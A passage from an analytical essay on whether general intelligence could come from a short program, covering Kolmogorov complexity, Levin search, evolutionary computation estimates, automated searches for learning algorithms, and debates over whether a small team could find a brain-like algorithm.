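| Training text of Kimi K2, at four bytes a token | 62 terabytes |
| List of the brain's connections | 460 terabytes |

### What a frontier lab adds

Running Karpathy's program for longer would not produce Kimi K3. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion weights, most of them divided among 896 "experts", of which only 16 work on any given token. This and other design changes make the model about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, which followed in the autumn, is the same size.

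A set of research notes, also titled *Kimi K3*, outlines the rest of the pipeline. Moonshot raised the length of text the model could handle in four stages, from about 8,000 tokens to a million. It then fine-tuned the model and used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train nine specialised versions. Finally, it trained a single model to imitate them. All this required custom software and a large collection of practice tasks.

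Some of these additions only save time, as Karpathy's remark suggests, but the choice of data and tasks determines what the model becomes good at. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model whose developers started with 19 datasets, expanded to 57 and adjusted the mixture throughout a training run of 12.5 trillion tokens. Such choices are part of the design, and they resemble the innate training signals that Marblestone expects to find in the brain.

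Even so, the design could be much shorter than the weights. If a lab's training software ran to a million lines of forty characters each, it would take up 40 megabytes, less than the functional genome. But the code isn't enough without the training data. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights and code but not its training data, and Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out that this leaves outsiders without a pipeline they could reproduce from scratch.

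### AlphaZero and the language model

The weights of some networks have a very short description. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It used no human games, so

K(weights) ≤ length of the code + length of the rules + length of the random seed + c.

A random seed is a short number from which a program generates all its "random" choices. If the code and rules take 100 kilobytes and the seed 32 bytes, the network's description is about 100 kilobytes long, while its tens of millions of weights take up roughly 100 megabytes. No ordinary compression program could shrink the weights a thousandfold, but rerunning the training would reproduce them. The original run used thousands of processors in parallel and isn't exactly repeatable, so somebody would have to write a version that does everything in a fixed order.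 Zador himself gives the search for the best Go-playing network as an example of a short wiring rule.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) find this result unsatisfying. By the standard measures, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, yet it plays better than any human. These measures ignore computing time, and an observer with unlimited time would have nothing to learn from AlphaZero's weights. The paper therefore defines *epiplexity* as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

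A rough way to measure how much a model has learned is to plot its error during training and take the area between the curve and its final level. If the error starts two bits per symbol above that level and falls steadily to it over a million symbols, the area is a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. By this kind of measure, computation can create information. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a few rules for switching squares on and off produce shapes that travel across the grid. An observer who can't calculate every square has to learn how these shapes behave, even though they aren't in the rules.

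For a language model, the inequality has another term:

K(weights) ≤ length of the code + length of the random seed + K(training text) + c.

The training text is full of facts that no short program could work out, such as surnames and old bus timetables. Even compressed to one bit per letter, the text for Kimi K2 would take up nearly 8 terabytes. Even if people and their bus timetables follow from short laws of physics, a description would still have to specify which of countless possible histories took place. A language model's weights therefore almost certainly have no short description, whereas AlphaZero's could be reproduced by rerunning a short training program and are stored in full only to avoid repeating that computation.

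How much of the text ends up in the weights is less clear. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues trained small language models on random strings, which a model can only memorise, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. If that held for Kimi K3, its capacity would be about 1.3 terabytes. Ordinary text has patterns, so a model can predict much of it without memorising it.

### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

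When DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that it was evidence against Hanson's emphasis on content and separately built modules. The program was simpler than its predecessor, with one network instead of two, and became superhuman after three days of training without using the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. Yudkowsky admitted that the program wasn't a general AI and that Go allows unlimited self-play.

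Hanson replied that computer scientists already had many simple, general tools, such as sorting and linear regression, that beat humans at particular tasks, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. He said most real problems still required complicated combinations of tools, and he doubted that another tool would change that. He thought the best evidence would be the actual complexity of systems with broad abilities, and the human brain seemed complex.

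A commenter who found Hanson more convincing said he would change his mind if AI systems became steadily more capable over a long period without becoming more complex. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, later commented under Yudkowsky's post that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple, standard network with a lot of computing power beat many specialised methods.

The record since then is mixed. The central learning method still fits in 200 lines of code, and one model now does work that would have required dozens of separate programs in 2017. But training pipelines have grown more elaborate, with changing mixtures of datasets and specialised versions trained separately. Few subjects are like Go, where the rules let a computer generate its own experience. Mathematics and programming are partly like this because software can check an answer, but for most other subjects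 no short set of rules contains the facts.

### Sutton on contents and methods

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed attempts to build human knowledge into systems for chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Each time, simpler methods that could use more computing power eventually performed better. He concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" because they reflect an endlessly complicated world. He therefore argued that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects or other agents, and should build in only the methods that can discover such things, mainly search and learning.

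On this view, researchers should look only for a short description of a learner and shouldn't expect one of an adult mind. Sutton would leave out of the learner the knowledge that Spelke thinks infants have from birth, such as knowledge of objects. This disagreement matters less for description length than it seems to, since evolution may have built in that knowledge to save infants time, while a machine with more data could learn it.

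The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in the same year that successful systems contain plenty of human insight. People had designed the image networks of the time to recognise an object wherever it appeared in a picture. Transformers lacked this built-in ability and needed far more pictures to make up for it, so the shortest design may be expensive to train.

### The genome as a forecast of cost

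In a 2020 report on when AI might transform the world, Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, used the genome's length to estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI. One of her six biological anchors assumed that the AI would have about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, roughly 750 million. She also assumed that each trial would need a long stretch of experience, since natural selection can favor a good genome only after an animal has lived with it. Her central estimate for this anchor was about 10³³ operations, and she gave the anchor a weight of 10%.

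Cotra's genome anchor gives an estimate more than 300 million times the computation for Kimi K2, although Kimi K3 has nearly 4,000 times as many weights as the anchor's limit. Cotra assumes that a computer would have to find the genome by trial and error, but AI developers mostly write the equivalent of the genome themselves and use the computer to fill in the learned content. Counting only the functional part of the genome would reduce her estimate about tenfold, which is little compared with the gap. The anchor shows that finding a short design by blind search can take an enormous amount of computation, but it has been a poor guide to how much computation people use for training.

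### Nielsen's thousand lines

In Neural Networks and Deep Learning, Nielsen predicted that nobody would ever find a program of up to a thousand lines, or a really easily described neural network, that implements artificial intelligence. He still advised researchers to act as though one existed, because optimists try more things and so discover more. He quoted the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who suggested in the 1980s that some of the developments people were promising might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away".

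Nielsen's standard was a system that matches or exceeds human thought. Nobody has trained one with a thousand lines of code, so his prediction still stands, but it looks much less safe than when he made it. Karpathy's program leaves 800 of those lines unused, and basic reinforcement learning would take a few hundred. With enough time, text and practice tasks, a program of that length could probably produce a model with very broad abilities, though perhaps not one equal to the best of 2026. If the text and tasks count as part of the program, Nielsen's prediction holds by a factor of more than a billion.

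Today's AI therefore supports the thesis as a claim about innate design. A learner far more broadly capable than any earlier machine needs at most tens of megabytes of design, and perhaps only kilobytes if speed doesn't matter. But the finished system has no known short description. The short training code also doesn't show that the trained network works by a single principle, because training could produce thousands of separate mechanisms inside it, much as Minsky imagined.

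### What human text may supply

A short program is supposed to reach general intelligence from ordinary experience, but language models train on far more text than a person could hear in a lifetime. Kimi K2's training text would take nearly 150,000 years to hear at 150 words a minute, day and night, assuming three-quarters of a word per token.

The text also comes from people, whose brains have whatever design evolution gave them. A model that learns to predict how people explain, plan and correct themselves may pick up some of that design. The text could easily contain it, since 62 terabytes is about a million times the size of the functional genome. If so, the model's counterpart to the brain's innate design is partly in the training code and partly in the data. Sutton made a related complaint in a 2025 interview, that language models learn to imitate people instead of learning from their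 own experience.

AlphaZero had no such help, but it learned only board games. A program that gained broad abilities from its own experience of a complicated world would be better evidence for a short general learner. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, comes closer. It learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, and it found diamonds in *Minecraft* without training on human play. In *Minecraft*, though, its training environment rewarded it for each of twelve milestones on the way to the diamond.

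## Why a short program can be hard to find

DreamerV3's twelve milestone rewards made its search for diamonds in Minecraft far easier. Suppose a player acting at random has a one in 100 chance of completing each step, once the earlier steps are done. Twelve steps take about 1,200 attempts if the game rewards each one and the player can build on it, but about 10^24 (100^12) if the game rewards only the diamond. How much search it takes to find a learning program also depends on whether a half-right program works better than a wrong one.

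### Searching without clues

Many ciphers use a key of 128 bits, which is 16 bytes. Somebody who has a message and its encrypted version can test a key in well under a microsecond. But a key with 127 correct bits produces the same kind of gibberish as any other wrong key, so the searcher can't tell when a guess is close, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying every key. A blind search through strings of n bits takes up to 2^n trials, which is about 3.4 × 10^38 for 128 bits. A billion computers, each testing a billion keys a second, would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

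Programs differ from keys in that many programs may do the same job. If one program in 2^k works, random guessing takes about 2^k trials, however long the programs are. A million-bit program in which only 40 bits have to be right, which is to say one with 40 bits of design information, takes about as many guesses to find as a 40-bit key.

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a search method that is as fast as any other, apart from a constant factor, on problems whose answers are quick to check. As Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, it runs all programs at once and gives a program of l bits a share 2^−l of the time. If some program of l bits solves the problem, the search takes at most 2^l times as long as running that program and checking its answer. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives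 a version for an ordinary computer:

1. Set a budget of t = 2 steps.
2. Run every program of up to log₂ t bits, allowing a program of l bits t × 2^−l steps, and check what it prints.
3. If nothing passes, double t and start again.

When t reaches 1,024, a three-bit program gets 128 steps and a ten-bit program gets one. If the right program has 20 bits and needs 1,000 steps, including the check, the bound is about a billion steps, or roughly a second on a laptop. If it has 60 bits and needs the same number of steps, the bound is more than 36,000 years on the same laptop.

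Levin search favours programs for which length plus log₂(running time) is small, so ten extra bits count against a program as much as running about a thousand times longer. The shortest program is therefore not always the easiest to find. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, points out that a shorter proof may be much harder to find than a longer one.

Testing a program for intelligence can also take a lot of computation. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 32 years. If testing each candidate program took that much computation, trying every combination of 20 bits, less than three characters of text, would take about 10^30 operations. That is some 300,000 times as many as it took to train Kimi K2.

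Levin is more hopeful than these numbers suggest. Human brains evolved for "jumping in trees", yet people have proved Fermat's last theorem, so he thinks brains must have efficient and fairly universal ways of guessing. Each wasted bit in the language used to express guesses doubles the search time, so a good guesser needs a language with almost no waste. People largely agree on what is neat and what is cumbersome, which suggests to Levin that brains have such a language, though he calls this just a feeling.

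All practical versions of his method give the search extra clues. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first such version. He chose the programming language carefully, set problems of increasing difficulty and let the search reuse pieces of earlier solutions.

### Logical depth

Even after somebody has found a short program, it may take a long time to run. The physicist Charles Bennett introduced logical depth as a measure of this. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) relates his example of three numbers. The number 2^136 + 1 has a short description and is quick to compute. A random number of 41 digits has no short description. The largest prime factor of 2^136 + 1 has a short description too, but getting the digits from it requires factoring, which takes much more work. (A modern laptop can do it in about a second, so today the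 example would need a bigger number.)

In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett defines an object as d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than necessary. A program that contains the whole object can always print it quickly. But if the object is deep, that program leaves much of it unexplained, and the short program that explains it is slow.

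Bennett proved a "slow growth law", which says that a fast process has only a low probability of turning a shallow object into a deep one. He illustrates this with a flask of sterile broth. Bacteria won't appear in the broth overnight, but if somebody adds a single bacterium, its descendants will soon fill the flask. The contents gain little depth as the bacteria multiply, because nearly all of the depth came in with the first bacterium.

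Bennett also calls an object *cryptic* if it is hard to work out a short program for it from the object itself, as it would be to guess a loaf's recipe by tasting it. This differs from depth, which is more like a long baking time. Brains may well be both deep and cryptic. Bennett regards even a single DNA molecule as evidence of a very long history, and neuroscientists cannot read off the brain's algorithm however many brains they examine.

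If brains are deep, a fast process could produce one only by starting from something already deep. Human text may be such a starting point for language models, so their rapid progress is weaker evidence than it seems about how long it would take to find general intelligence without human examples.

### How much computation evolution used

Evolution did find general intelligence without examples. Cotra estimated how much computation that took by adding up the activity of all nervous systems since the first animals with neurons:

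- Neurons have existed for roughly 600 million years, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds.
- At any moment there were about 10^21 animals, most of them as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm.
- Each performed about 10,000 operations a second.

Multiplying these gives 10^41 operations, about 3 × 10^16 times the computation used to train Kimi K2. Cotra estimated a roughly 90% chance that this much computation or less would be enough to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods.

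*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) counts neurons instead of animals. It assumes that 10^25 neurons are alive at a time, about a tenth of them in insects, and that a computer would have to replay a billion years of evolution in one year. Its estimates range from 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron is, but its own inputs give 10^34 for the lower end. At the corrected rate, a year of computing comes to about 3 × 10^41 operations, which is close to Cotra's total. The upper end is ten billion times higher.

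Both estimates leave out the environment the animals lived in, an objection raised in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022). Evolution took place in an existing physical world, but a programmer would have to simulate the ponds and predators as well as the neurons. One reply was that simple games might serve as the environment instead. Shulman and Bostrom also thought that an artificial environment could work better than a copy of nature.

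Engineers have several other ways to save computation. They don't have to evolve a metabolism or an immune system. They can simulate only as many organisms as the search needs, whereas the number of worms in nature depends on the food supply. They can also test for intelligence directly, while in nature an intelligent animal can die in a flood before it breeds. Training by backpropagation gets much more information from each trial, because it calculates how every connection should change, while natural selection depends only on how many offspring an animal leaves. Shulman and Bostrom said that, for all anyone knew, the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

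Cotra noted that DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned the video game *StarCraft II*, took about 10^23 operations to train. By her figures, all the nervous systems on Earth performed that many in a hundredth of a second, during which evolution would have made almost no progress. Training the language model Kimi K2 took as many operations as they performed in a third of a second. Engineers therefore need far less computation than evolution did for skills that people can define or demonstrate. It is less clear how much they would need to find a general learner without demonstrations.

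### Observers always find that intelligence evolved

Evolution produced intelligence with 10^41 operations, but Shulman and Bostrom explain why a search might need more. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. In a large enough universe it would still evolve somewhere, and the inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced them. They would find the same if intelligence evolved on almost every planet with life. If it is as rare as one in 10^1000, repeating Earth's computation would almost certainly fail.

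Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all observers. Every evolved observer sees a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that is common or rare, so observing this is not evidence for either possibility. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers like you. This multiplies the odds of easy over hard evolution by 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom remark that this could overwhelm even extremely strong contrary evidence, which some people may find objectionable.

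Under the first assumption, developments that observers didn't need in their own ancestry can still provide evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants are also clever, and their lines split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, respectively. Human observers would exist even if octopuses had never become clever, so these cases are evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a clever animal without extraordinary luck.

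The separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses doesn't show that every step to human-level intelligence is easy to find. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and the evolution of neurons could have been the unlikely step. The way an octopus learns might also be incapable of producing science, however large its brain became. And only one species has reached the human level, though Shulman and Bostrom note that the first to do so may prevent others by taking over the planet.

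Timing is another source of evidence. Suppose evolution had to pass n "hard" steps in order, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all n steps happen in time, they tend to be spread evenly over the whole period, however much they differ in difficulty. If T is the length of the habitable period, the chance that the last step comes by time t is

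(t/T)^n.

Earth took 4.5 billion years to produce humans and perhaps had another 1.1 billion in which to do so. If this required seven hard steps, the chance of finishing within 4.5 billion years is (4.5/5.6)^7, or about 21%. With 100 steps, it is about three in ten billion. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and two of them are very unlikely to fall in the six million years since the human lineage split from that of chimpanzees.

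*Computation complexity of AGI design* proposes that a "hard" module appeared by luck in a chimpanzee-like ancestor, after which ordinary selection quickly improved the rest of the brain. It speculates that the difficulty of designing a general AI grows exponentially with the program's length, so people would have to copy the module from the brain. A reader replied that the length of the shortest solution is a poor guide to the difficulty, because any working program would do. Human and ape brains are also very similar, which makes a lucky new module less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

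The record of AI research is free of this selection effect, because people would be here to ask the question even if every attempt to build a learning machine had failed. Engineers got broad abilities from simple training methods within about eighty years of the first electronic computers, which is good evidence that at least some routes are not absurdly improbable. But this search didn't start from scratch either, since the engineers and their training text were products of evolution.

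### Too simple to design

"Mechanisms too simple for humans to design", an essay by the blogger Malmesbury, gives a different reason why short designs are hard to find. Malmesbury argues that people can't build a working butterfly because butterflies are too simple, not because they are too complex, which is the usual explanation. In the section "You are simpler than Microsoft Word", Malmesbury points out that the human genome takes up less space than the word processor. On this argument, natural selection can maintain only a limited amount of DNA, so organisms have to do a great deal with very little of it, and human engineers are bad at working that way.

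A compact design is difficult to engineer because almost any change affects several functions at once, so most partial improvements also break something. For example, the gene Sonic hedgehog helps arrange the fingers, the spinal cord and the face. An engineer would probably use a separate part for each, and could then improve the fingers without affecting the face.

Readers made several objections:

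- Word's size is a poor measure of how short it could be. Its makers care about development time and cost, and early versions came on about ten floppy disks.
- Programmers can write very compact code when they try. The game *.kkrieger* has detailed levels, several weapons, enemies and music in less than 100 kilobytes. One reader guessed that a version made with a modern game engine would take at least a gigabyte.
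- People often invent mechanisms simpler than a butterfly, such as shovels and the wax motor that locks a washing machine. Malmesbury agreed with this one and admitted to having underestimated human designers.
- DNA and Word run on different machines, so their lengths are hard to compare.

The argument about maintaining DNA also relies on limits that are much looser for sexual species than people once thought. But the claim about engineering is plausible and doesn't depend on why organisms are compact. That claim matters less for AI, because nobody has to find the most compact version first. Karpathy's 200 lines, published seven years after GPT-2, condensed methods that other people had already made work in much longer programs.

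### What automated searches have found

Computers have searched for learning algorithms directly. An early attempt, *AutoML-Zero* by Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), started from empty programs. Each program had three parts, one to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the answers. The search could fill them with 65 basic operations, roughly those that students meet by the end of high school. In each cycle it did the following:

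1. Delete the oldest program in the population.
2. Pick ten programs at random and test which is best at learning small tasks.
3. Copy the winner, usually with a random change, such as a new instruction.

Even for a trivial task, good programs could be as rare as one in 10^12, or about 40 bits. Random guessing therefore made too little progress, but evolutionary search rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation. It then improved them with techniques researchers also use, such as averaging the weights over time. The experiments ran for five days on 100 to 1,000 processor cores, and each core tested 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, so a run could test between about 90 billion and four trillion programs. Evolutionary search's advantage over guessing shows that partly correct learning programs, unlike partly correct cipher keys, can score better than wrong ones. But the tasks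 were tiny, such as telling two kinds of shrunken picture apart, and people had chosen the programs' three-part structure.

Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used an automated search to find a better rule for reinforcement learning than the ones people had designed. They had many agents learn video games using a rule supplied by a second neural network, then adjusted that network in whatever direction would have raised the agents' scores. The search used about 1,000 of Google's specialised processor cores for 64 hours, or at most about 1.5 × 10^22 operations.

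The resulting rule, Disco57, scored 13.86 on 57 Atari games, where a typical human player scores 1, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). It also worked on games that the search had not used, including *NetHack*, and a version discovered with more varied environments did even better. The agents learned to predict things no one had specified, such as large upcoming rewards. However, the rule is a trained network rather than a few lines of code. It governs how an agent learns, and people designed the rest of the agent.

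Later searches use language models to suggest the changes. In *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve rewrote algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. It found a variant of a standard method that gives less weight to past results when they have been changing quickly, and the variant beat the best existing methods. The output is ordinary code, so it is closer to the short program that the thesis is about. But a language model has been trained on thousands of papers on learning algorithms, and its suggestions start close to what people already know. AutoML-Zero had much less of this help and got only as far as small networks.

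## Whether a short algorithm could be found by a small team

If general intelligence has a short description, it is tempting to conclude that a few people could find it cheaply. John Carmack has come close to saying so. In the 2022 interview in which he expected the code to run to tens of thousands of lines, he also bet that fewer than six key insights were missing, each short enough for the back of an envelope. Written out, the inference needs three premises besides the short program:

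1. Some program for general intelligence is short.
2. Only a few new ideas separate present knowledge from that program.
3. People can test those ideas on hardware that a small group can afford.
4. Nobody with more resources gets there first.
5. So a small team could be the first to find the program.

Even six insights can take many trials to find. Suppose researchers have 100 plausible ideas, and six of them are right. If each right idea improves the program once the earlier ones are in place, finding all six takes at most 100 + 99 + … + 95 = 585 trials. If the ideas help only when all six are combined, the researchers have about 1.2 billion sets to try. Even in the easier case, at two weeks a trial, a team with one machine could need about 22 years. A company with 100 machines could test all the remaining ideas at once in each of six rounds and finish in twelve weeks.

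### Byrnes's case

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025) is the fullest recent defence of the claim that a small team could find the algorithm. He argues that developers of language models use huge amounts of computing and engineering to make up for the simple core algorithm they lack, and he takes the human cortex as proof that something better exists.

Byrnes's guess that one gaming GPU would be enough fits his other numbers fairly well. He expects the new kind of AI to need a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10²². Ten H100s, a common data-centre chip, perform roughly 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed and would need 23 days. Byrnes expects researchers with about that much hardware to train a system to adult human level in perhaps a couple of weeks. He thinks it might take many months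 with a single gaming card.

He gives several reasons to expect only 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first impressive results and superintelligence. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like AI would have to work its way up from nothing, as AlphaZero did in Go, so by the time it did anything that language models couldn't, it would have nearly everything it needed. Its makers could then add neurons, run it faster or make copies. If they got stuck, they could turn to some 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would be much easier to use once somebody understood the brain's method in outline. He also argues that slow progress requires a bottleneck that lasts through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't see what it would be.

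Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years excludes the work before the first impressive results. He says this earlier stage takes a lot of effort, and guesses that the new paradigm is 5 to 25 years away. Even if he is right about everything else, his argument shows only that a small team could do the work that remains after those results.

### One idea or twenty

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in a comment under the post. He thinks a guide of about 30 pages could convey the core of modern language models, yet getting from that core to the systems of 2025 took many years of research. A simple core therefore doesn't mean development will be quick.

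Greenblatt also expects weak versions of a new paradigm to come first and to work only with a great deal of hardware. He thinks somebody with a large cluster would train a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Developers could also combine the new method with imitation of human text, which would make it useful sooner and its progress smoother. Even AlphaZero supports Byrnes less than it appears to. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled human level at Go to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. That improvement may require little new research, but it could turn a project that needs ten chips into one that needs 3,000.

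Byrnes answered that imitation would hinder the new kind of learner. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means, and a module that made her repeat his words would not help her learn. This is a reason to doubt one way of combining the methods, but developers could try many others.

Another commenter argued that natural selection improves a design in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm was probably useful when it appeared. There might be twenty such innovations, each hard to discover, and the genome has plenty of room for them all. Researchers who found some of them would then have a mediocre general AI, with much work left. A third person pointed out that people needn't find the parts in the order evolution did. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that worked, but somebody who copies a modern one piece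 by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. Both arguments are sound, and nobody knows the brain's algorithm well enough to choose between them.

### Why nobody has found it yet

Another objection, which Byrnes associates with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that somebody would already have found a much more powerful method if one existed. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with huge profit potential. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These examples show that people can overlook simple ideas for a long time, although no one had spent billions of dollars trying to improve suitcases.

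Christiano's own view partly favours small teams. He guessed in 2018, in a passage Byrnes quotes, that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and ordinary software of 2017, could nearly match that year's AI in three years, which is only 60 person-years of work. But if ideas come that easily once the hardware exists, many groups will have them at about the same time, and there is no particular reason to expect a small team to be first.

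Small groups have made large advances on modest hardware. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained the network that started the boom in deep learning in about six days on two gaming GPUs. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer and trained their largest model in three and a half days on eight GPUs. But the 2012 network combined methods from the 1980s with more than a million pictures that other people had labelled, and the transformer's broad abilities appeared only after companies had trained much larger versions.

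### Where the gains have come from

If AI improved through a long series of separate discoveries, a small team would have little chance of making them all. Researchers had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed important innovations from small models to measure how much each contributed. The innovations they tested together explained less than a factor of ten, and they estimated from other studies that the remaining innovations contributed less than another factor of ten.

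Most of the rest seems to come from a few changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, according to MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the same group. The main one is the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to transformers. Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one in a run of 10¹⁸ operations, and its advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in computation. In a run of 10²³ operations, it is 64 times as efficient. The same algorithm therefore helps a large company much more than a team with little hardware.

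People often cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of what ingenuity can do with limited hardware. The final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which used more powerful chips. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale. V3's final run alone would cost $5.6 million at two dollars per GPU-hour.

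Byrnes discussed these measurements in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* in February 2026. He concluded that, apart from the transformer and the correct choice of model size, improvements to the core learning algorithm had made training at most about ten times as efficient since 2018. That is about 30% a year, far below the threefold or fourfold yearly gains that people often quote.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a program by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggested that this 600-fold saving could come from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), fitting the software to the chips (2.5) and better training text (8). The split is a guess, but it shows that training costs can fall this much without a large improvement in the algorithm.

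He infers that researchers get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they start on a new method, which supports his expectation of a quick finish. He also thinks the future paradigm he expects would depend much less on data and computing power, which would remove two of the main causes of gradual progress. He calls the comparison weak evidence and says he has no experience training language models.

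One reader listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including an optimiser that roughly doubles efficiency. Gundlach's group replied that their paper covered only the period up to 2023. Other readers objected that Byrnes had put reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers in a separate category, although it gave models abilities in mathematics and programming that earlier ones lacked. This is a serious omission if the question is how many ideas general intelligence takes. The evidence suggests that progress has come from a few large ideas and many small ones, with much of it due to data and scale.

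Matching an existing result takes far less computation than achieving it first. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, estimates that the computation needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. A reader on LessWrong objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of computation to compensate for inefficient methods. Even so, a small team can often reproduce a result at low cost a year or two later. Large companies can copy a small team's published idea just as easily, and they have more chips to develop it with.

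### The Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to explain how intelligence could have a simple core that researchers hadn't found. A million-dollar prize had not produced a proof, but he said this didn't mean the proof had to be long or intricate. Many proofs are elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover.

Seventeen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of 175,187 files, about 17 million lines in total, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that on 25 November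 Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines. It proves the same theorems and passed the same kinds of check.

The proof had become about 220 times shorter in five days. The length of a first working version is therefore poor evidence of how short a thing can be, and this applies to AI training code too. But 76,000 lines at forty characters each is still 3 megabytes, not counting Mathlib, the library of established mathematics on which both versions rely. In a note that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote that the argument contained "an astounding amount of mathematics". He expects massive simplification, but so far the example doesn't show that the answer was simple all along.

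Some proof of the hypothesis always had a short description in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity. A program of perhaps tens of kilobytes could list all possible Lean proofs in order of length and stop at the first that proves the hypothesis. We now know that it would stop, but almost certainly not before the stars had burned out. Alpöge and Claude succeeded because they had much better guidance than such a program.

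Some of that guidance came from other people's mathematics. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) cites a number theorist's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. It also cites *Quanta*'s account of months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. An earlier attempt failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a related bound, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that that attempt took about 60 copies of Claude a day and a half.

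The proof does support Byrnes on one point, which is that a long record of failure is weak evidence of how close a discovery is. Mowshowitz notes that in July forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a proof in the 2040s.

One mathematician directed the work, but his main tool was a model that a very large company had spent years and a great deal of money developing, so the case is weaker evidence for small teams than it first appears. A learning algorithm is also harder to check than a proof. The proof checker Lean can reject a wrong step at once, whereas researchers may have to train a system for weeks to find out whether an idea works.

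### What new ventures can afford

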